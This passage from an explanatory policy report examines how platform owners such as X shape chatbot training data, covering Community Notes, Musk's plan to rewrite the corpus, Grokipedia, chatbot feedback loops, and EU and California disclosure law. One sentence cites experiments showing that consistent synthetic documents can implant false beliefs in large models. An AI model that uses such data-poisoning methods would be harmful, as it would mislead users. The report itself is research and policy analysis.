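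No public evidence shows that an owner has used bans, ranking or removals to change a model's beliefs. Companies have other reasons for these decisions, and any effect on a model may be accidental. X would be a good test case, because Musk restored many banned accounts after buying it in 2022. Researchers could train one model on posts from before he restored them and another on posts from after, then ask both about rumours that those accounts had spread.

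### Exclusive data and competition

An owner also decides which other developers may use its posts. Fortune (2024) reported that X's 2024 privacy policy lets outside "collaborators" train AI models on user data unless the user opts out, and compared this to Reddit's licensing business. In 2025 X changed its rules for software developers to forbid training foundation models on its posts. X can therefore supply posts to some companies and refuse them to others.

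Exclusive access to a platform's posts could lead chatbots to make different errors. A model trained directly on X may learn a rumour in its original form, along with the replies that dispute it. A rival without access would mostly learn about the rumour from news articles, which might debunk it or repeat it as fact. The owner's model could end up either more or less accurate than its rivals, depending on how well the platform's users correct one another.

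In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content and YouTube videos for AI. People who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use them for AI without payment, while YouTube's rules bar rival developers from training on the same videos. The Commission is also concerned that publishers who refuse to let Google use their pages in AI answers would lose their place in its search results. Opening an investigation does not mean the Commission has found that Google broke the law.

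The value of exclusive data depends on whether it contains knowledge that rivals can't get elsewhere. Some specialist forums contain such knowledge, whereas thousands of posts about a football match may add little to the published reports. Although SpaceX owns X, it has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train Grok, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*.

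Regulators could require a developer that owns a platform to offer rivals the same data on fair terms. That would weaken the owner's advantage and might let outside researchers study the posts. It would also put the platform's rumours into more companies' models and spread users' data more widely. Giving access only to researchers would avoid some of these problems, but it wouldn't help competing developers.

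### Weights and Community Notes

An owner can give its platform more weight in training because the posts are cheap, recent or useful, or because it wants the model to reflect them. None of the owners above has published how much weight each data source gets in training its current models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them favours its own platform.

Giving a whole platform a single weight is crude, and a developer that owns the platform has enough information to do better. It can see when an account joined, how often moderators removed its posts, and whether users edited a claim after someone corrected it. It may also be able to tell that a thousand similar posts came from accounts under common control, while an outsider with only the text might mistake them for independent reports.

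X also has Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. X has published the method it uses to decide which notes to show. Its core is a prediction of how contributor *u* will rate note *n*:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the average rating and *i<sub>u</sub>* is how generous the contributor usually is. The algorithm infers a scale of viewpoints from past ratings and places contributors and notes on it at positions *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>*. The product of these positions accounts for people liking notes that suit their own side. The remaining term, *i<sub>n</sub>*, measures the note's support across viewpoints, and it generally has to reach 0.40 for the note to appear.

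Suppose 100 people rate a note, 90 of them from one political group. If 80 of those 90 approve and nobody from the other group does, the note can score lower than one with 70 approvals split equally between the two groups. This makes it harder for one group to get its own notes accepted just by having more raters.

A developer could give less weight to posts with these notes attached, or train on each post and its note as a single document, so that the claim always appears with its correction. It could also use the notes to train a classifier to detect false claims, which ordinary quality classifiers don't do.

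Community Notes are an imperfect guide to accuracy. Most posts never get a note, so the absence of one is weak evidence that a post is accurate. Notes can also appear after a rumour has spread, and people with different politics can agree on something false. X publishes the notes and their ratings for anyone to download, so other developers can use them too. X's advantage is that it also has the posts and the records of the accounts behind them.

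There appears to be no published evidence that any owner uses such records to make a pretrained model more accurate. The nearest example is a pilot that X began in July 2025, in which AI programs draft notes and people rate them. X staff and academic researchers have proposed using the ratings to train these programs. That would reward them for writing notes that people with different views find helpful, but it wouldn't change which posts Grok learns from.

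### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Musk has proposed a more drastic change than reweighting. On 20 June 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*), he posted that a new version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result (The Decoder). He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much "garbage", and had earlier accused Grok of "parroting legacy media".

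Musk then asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, specifying that they should be politically incorrect but true. PolitiFact found that many of the replies were false, including claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. xAI has not published a list of any replies it used, so it is unclear what, if anything, Grok learned from them.

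Musk explained the method at a conference that September. Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and write a corrected version, according to Fortune (2025). He said he intended to do the same with books, PDFs and websites (quoted in Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*).

Rewriting can do something that filtering can't, which is to turn a false statement into a true one. It can also do the reverse. Let *p* be the share of statements about a claim that are true, *a* the fraction of false statements that the rewriting corrects, and *b* the fraction of true statements that it makes false. The new true share is

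$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

In the corpus with 700 true sentences about knuckle cracking and 300 false ones, rewriting that corrects 80% of the false sentences and makes 2% of the true ones false would raise the true share from 70% to about 93%. If the rewriting model has the facts wrong, and it corrects only 10% of the false sentences and makes 60% of the true ones false, the share falls to 31%. A model that learned a popular misconception from the original corpus could make this mistake on every page that mentions the subject.

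The errors would also be consistent with one another. Krestnikov's models had slight resistance to scattered errors but none to consistent ones, so replacing many writers' text with a single model's could remove some of that protection. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with synthetic documents suggest that consistent rewritten text can implant a false belief even in a model with 70 billion parameters.

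xAI could reduce this risk by keeping the original documents, checking changes against independent sources and testing the retrained model on disputed facts. Musk's descriptions of the plan don't show that it has taken these steps, or how much rewritten text has gone into any released version of Grok.

People at xAI have certainly intervened in Grok's answers by other means. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but called it unauthorised. This change and Grok's incidents that July are evidence of control through instructions, which is quicker than retraining and easier to reverse.

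### Grokipedia

The clearest public product of the rewriting idea is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok that xAI launched in October 2025. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that more than half of Grokipedia's entries largely copied Wikipedia. A smaller group, often on more sensitive subjects, differed substantially from Wikipedia and used less reputable sources.

DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports that about 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, lead to sources that Wikipedia's editors have classified as deprecated or generally unreliable. According to figures it quotes from the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis, 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages on controversial subjects cite some generally unreliable sources, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's.

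These figures are based on Wikipedia's own ratings, which Musk regards as biased. A citation to a poor source also doesn't prove that the sentence it supports is false, and a longer article is more likely to include at least one. The comparison is still a reason to worry about the rewriting plan, because the changes are concentrated on subjects where people already disagree about the facts.

A year after Grokipedia launched, Adair (2026) gave it some credit in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, noting that AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Rewriting can therefore add accurate information as well as errors, and a fair test would have to count both.

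Readers have few ways to correct the errors. They can suggest changes, but when PolitiFact (2025) examined Grokipedia, they could not see past edits as they can on Wikipedia. In 2026, Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggestions for months. Masnick and Moody, in *grokipedia*, describe a test in which the publication Lawfare submitted the simple fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public. The request stayed in review, as did similar ones that other users had sent since the day after the sale on 12 June.

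Lawfare concluded that Grokipedia had stopped accepting updates in April. *Grokipedia Маска тихо сломалась* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 13,000 edits were waiting for review by August. The Russian business site RB.RU later reported that reviews had resumed and that Grok was checking the pages on Barack Obama and Musk. During the pause, a false statement could have stayed online for months after a reader reported it.

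Other chatbots use Grokipedia too. The Guardian found in January 2026 that ChatGPT cited it in some answers. The marketing company Ahrefs later counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia by AI tools and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). That is about one citation of Grokipedia for every 70 of Wikipedia. The ratio could be very different for subjects that few other pages cover.

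These citations come from retrieval and don't show that any model learned from Grokipedia in training. But its articles are on the public web, where crawlers can collect them, and its site map listed 5.9 million pages. The articles could also pass quality classifiers easily, since these classifiers favour encyclopedic writing. If xAI's rewriting introduced an error, a rival developer could train on it without using any data directly from xAI.

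### When the chatbot posts back

Grok also replies to people in public threads on X, so its answers become posts. If xAI later trains on those posts, the next version of Grok will learn partly from its predecessor's answers. The effect depends on how much Grok writes and how it produces its answers.

Let *h* be the true share of people's posts about a claim, *g* the true share of the chatbot's posts about it, and *s* the chatbot's share of all the posts. The true share in the combined text is

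$$p = (1-s)h + sg$$

The table shows the result when the chatbot writes one post in five.

| True share of people's posts | What the chatbot posts | True share of all posts |
|---:|---|---:|
| 45% | True and false versions in the same proportion as people | 45% |
| 45% | Only the more common version, which is false | 36% |
| 55% | Only the more common version, which is true | 64% |
| 80% | Only the false version, because of a bad instruction | 64% |

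A chatbot that reproduces the existing proportions of answers leaves them unchanged, but one that always gives the most likely answer enlarges the majority, whether right or wrong. A rumour's small lead could therefore grow even if no one else starts to believe it.

The last row shows how an error can move from a chatbot's instructions into training data. When the chatbot writes one in five posts about the claim, the true version still has a majority. If it wrote half of them, the true share would fall to 40%, and a model trained on those posts might repeat the falsehood even after the developer had removed the instruction. This calculation leaves out any posts in which people repeat or correct the chatbot's answer.

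Grok has already picked up its own earlier output through search, when it found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its surname. There is no comparable public evidence that a false claim has gone from Grok's posts into its pretraining and back into its answers. X's terms permit training on Grok's posts, but xAI could exclude them.

A platform's owner is better placed than anyone else to remove its chatbot's posts from the training data, because it has a record of which posts the chatbot wrote. It can remove them even if they read like a person's. Text that users copy from a private chat and post under their own names is harder to catch, although the owner could compare posts with its chat logs. A rival that crawls the same thread doesn't have those logs, so it may count the chatbot's claim as one more independent report.

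## What must developers disclose about platform data?

A company that trains a chatbot on posts from its own platform can count them, but outsiders learn only what the company publishes. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Neither requires them to state how much came from each platform.

### The EU's template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The models behind the leading chatbots far exceed that threshold.

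Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers data from every stage of training, but not pages the model retrieves when in use, unless it also learns from them. Social media posts can come under several headings, which require different levels of detail.

A developer that gets posts from a public dataset compiled by someone else has to name the dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the developer's public data of that type, such as text. Reddit's 2.9% share of Dolma would fall just below this threshold. A developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a Reddit archive of 300 billion tokens unnamed, although that is more than three times the size of Dolma's Reddit data. Common Crawl also counts as a public dataset, so a developer that gets forum threads from it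 doesn't have to list the sites it contains.

A developer must list the top 10% of domain names its own crawler collected pages from, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A large platform would probably appear on the list, but only as a name such as "reddit.com", without the amount of content taken or the subreddits it came from.

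Developers have to disclose the least about licensed data. A developer that pays a platform for posts only has to tick a box to say that it has licences, and state whether they cover text, images, audio or video. The Commission's reason is that the rights holders are parties to these agreements, although the people who wrote the posts usually aren't.

A developer that owns a platform must also state whether it trained on data from users of its other products, including social media, and describe those products in general terms.

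The Commission chose not to require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, because it wanted to protect trade secrets. Developers report the total amount of text by picking one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. Even a completed template would therefore not show how much weight a platform's posts had in training.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Omnibus, a law adopted shortly before that date, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but not this duty, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fines can reach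 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Enforcement is at an early stage. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether a developer used particular works.

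### What two summaries reveal

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) show how much a reader can learn in practice.

| Information | Grok 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | None named | Common Crawl |
| Websites crawled | Categories only | Categories only |
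| Licensed data | Yes, no licensor named | Partnerships, no partner named |
| Data from the company's own products | Yes, but describes only Grok | Yes, including ChatGPT and Codex |
| Social media | Posts, images and videos given as examples | Not mentioned |

xAI discloses that it pretrained Grok 4.5 on social media posts, but not which platforms they came from or how many there were. X appears only in an answer about opt-outs, where xAI says it doesn't train on data from X users who have opted out. This implies that it trains on data from other X users. But when asked to describe its other services that supplied user data, xAI mentioned only conversations with Grok.

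OpenAI disclosed even less about social media. Its summary names no partners, so it doesn't mention the company's agreement with Reddit. OpenAI says its partnerships may include the right to display content to users, access to non-public material, or both. Some forum threads probably reached GPT-6 Astra through Common Crawl, but readers can't estimate how many from the summary.

Neither company listed any domain names. Both gave almost the same categories in the same order, from academic repositories to "region-specific portals". The template's instructions give "example.com" as the format, though the companies might argue that categories are enough because the Commission's notice, which is less specific, describes the list as a summary in narrative form. The AI Office does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether categories are acceptable.

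### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how it cleaned them. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) lists all 12.

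"Sources or owners" could mean that a developer has to name each platform, but the law doesn't specify how detailed a high-level summary must be. It also sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably have to use its general law against unfair competition, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Companies have disclosed little so far. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings lacked details about particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers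 to base their disclosures on these filings.

The disclosures can also be hard to reconcile. In its California disclosure, OpenAI dates the start of its data collection to around 2018, but in its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, it lists a crawling period starting in about March 2013. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earlier date may refer to when someone else first archived the pages.

### xAI's lawsuit

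xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that its choice of datasets is valuable because it is secret, so forced publication amounts to taking its property without compensation. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could tell rivals what data to collect. It also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

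California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which helps people compare AI systems and understand where the systems' biases might come from. It also says xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Several groups support the state. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products.

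On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech, and reasoned that consumers could use them to judge a model. A consumer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on medical data. But Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win later, since evidence might show that such general summaries are of little use to consumers.

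xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard arguments on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Legal experts worry that a broad ruling for xAI could undo other AI transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

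*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that if California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable. But vague summaries are also less useful to consumers, which weakens the state's reason for requiring them. xAI has since published some of the same kinds of information in the EU, including when its crawler collected data and whether it trained on synthetic text, so it would be hard to argue that those details must stay secret for Grok 4.5.

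### Privacy law and public posts

Privacy law can keep posts out of a corpus. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, even if the data is public. It can ask for consent or rely on a "legitimate interest" that people's rights and interests don't outweigh.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X under this law because X's European company is in Dublin. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and made the commitment permanent in September. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether X had a lawful basis for training Grok on such posts.

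Shortly before Meta began training on the public posts of adults in the EU, a German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May 2025. After a preliminary review, it held that Meta could rely on a legitimate interest without asking for consent, partly because users could object. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, had asked for changes to the plan but didn't block it. Hamburg's data protection commissioner started an urgent procedure against Meta and then dropped it.

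Ten leading AI developers changed how they handle personal data, or promised to, after the UK's data protection regulator intervened, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*.

The X and Meta cases concerned consent and legal basis, not whether the posts were true. If someone posts a rumour and later corrects it, both posts have the same status under these rulings, and opting out removes both. Privacy decisions can therefore change what a model learns, but any effect on its accuracy is incidental.

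### Does any rule require accuracy?

A few rules concern accuracy, but none requires developers in the EU or the United States to train a general chatbot on a factually reliable corpus. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. In 2025 the privacy group noyb used this rule in a complaint against OpenAI, after ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children. The rule covers false statements about identifiable people, so it wouldn't apply to a myth about knuckle cracking.

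The AI Act also requires training data for high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible. These systems include some that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. The AI Omnibus postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for systems like these and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A chatbot that answers everyday health questions is not automatically high-risk.

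China's 2023 measures on generative AI are more direct, requiring developers to take steps to make training data more truthful and accurate. They also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so an official could use them against an accurate source that contradicts the government. Waight and colleagues' findings on state media show why government control of information doesn't guarantee accuracy.

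In the United States, a July 2025 executive order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking". Truth-seeking models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and obtain documents about the models.

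These rules apply to a model's answers and set no standard for its training corpus. A seller can comply in part by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and the order directs agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. A company could therefore sell a model to the government without revealing how much of its training text came from social media. The order also doesn't set a maximum error rate or name a test of truthfulness. Its main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, which could let officials' politics influence what counts as neutral.

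The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) could also cover false answers, because it requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public health. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the search engine category and Reddit in the platform category, according to *EU Designates ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Under DSA* (Mills, 2026). If ChatGPT spread a dangerous health myth widely, OpenAI might have to act, but it could change ChatGPT's search or instructions without changing the training data.

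### Researchers' access to platforms

The DSA also lets researchers study the posts themselves. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must let eligible researchers use their public data to study systemic risks. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request non-public data, such as how widely a platform recommended a post. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

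With this access, a team could follow a rumour across X and record when corrections appeared, but it would still need Grok's corpus to find out whether xAI had trained on those posts. ChatGPT's designation might also let approved researchers request data from OpenAI. They would have to show that they needed the data to study a systemic risk, so it is unclear whether they could get training data this way.

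Platforms have resisted outside research. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. In the United States, which has no equivalent law, X sued two non-profits that had scraped posts to study hate speech. Ninth Circuit judges seemed to doubt X's claims at a hearing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

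### Proposals for further disclosure

Developers could publish the number of tokens they used from each platform. To be useful, the figures would have to show how much text remained after filtering and how many times the model trained on it. The counts would still miss posts quoted in news articles or rewritten by a language model.

The effort required is a fairly weak objection to this proposal. Meta published the full training data mixture for its first LLaMA model, and developers that keep web addresses can count tokens by site. Listing individual works is much harder. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that a proposed state law requiring developers to identify copyrighted works is practically impossible to follow, because the necessary information often doesn't exist.

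Trade secrecy is a stronger objection, since a rival could copy a successful data mixture without paying for the experiments behind it. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing rounded figures a year after release, or by giving exact figures to a regulator in confidence. Sokhansanj notes that another California law, SB 53, already lets AI developers redact trade secrets from their public disclosures.

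Another proposal would separate the staff who run a platform from those who train the model. The model team would get posts on the same terms as an outside customer, and the platform team couldn't promote or remove posts to influence training. This would make deliberate manipulation harder but would do nothing about ordinary rumours. The model team could also lose access to account records that might help it discount coordinated posts.

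Outsiders would have trouble checking such a separation, especially at a company where one person controls both sides. A US law requiring the separation might also face a free-speech challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, at least for feeds like Facebook's.

Independent audits would provide the most direct evidence about a model's factual beliefs. An auditor with access to the corpus could count the posts for and against each rumour on a list of known rumours, then ask the model about each one, with search off, before and after post-training. The AI Office can already demand documents and access to models for evaluation, but the training summary rules don't require an audit like this.

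Auditors could keep the data confidential and publish only their results, which would put trade secrets at less risk than public token counts would. Audits would cost more than publishing counts, particularly if the auditor had to retrain models to test whether a platform's data caused a belief. The auditor would also have to choose which claims to test, and how, before seeing any results.

An audit of a model's answers requires someone to decide which claims are false, and if the US government penalised a company for those answers, it would probably face a First Amendment challenge. An audit would be easier to defend if it published its list of claims and evidence, reported how often the model repeated each claim, and set no pass mark.
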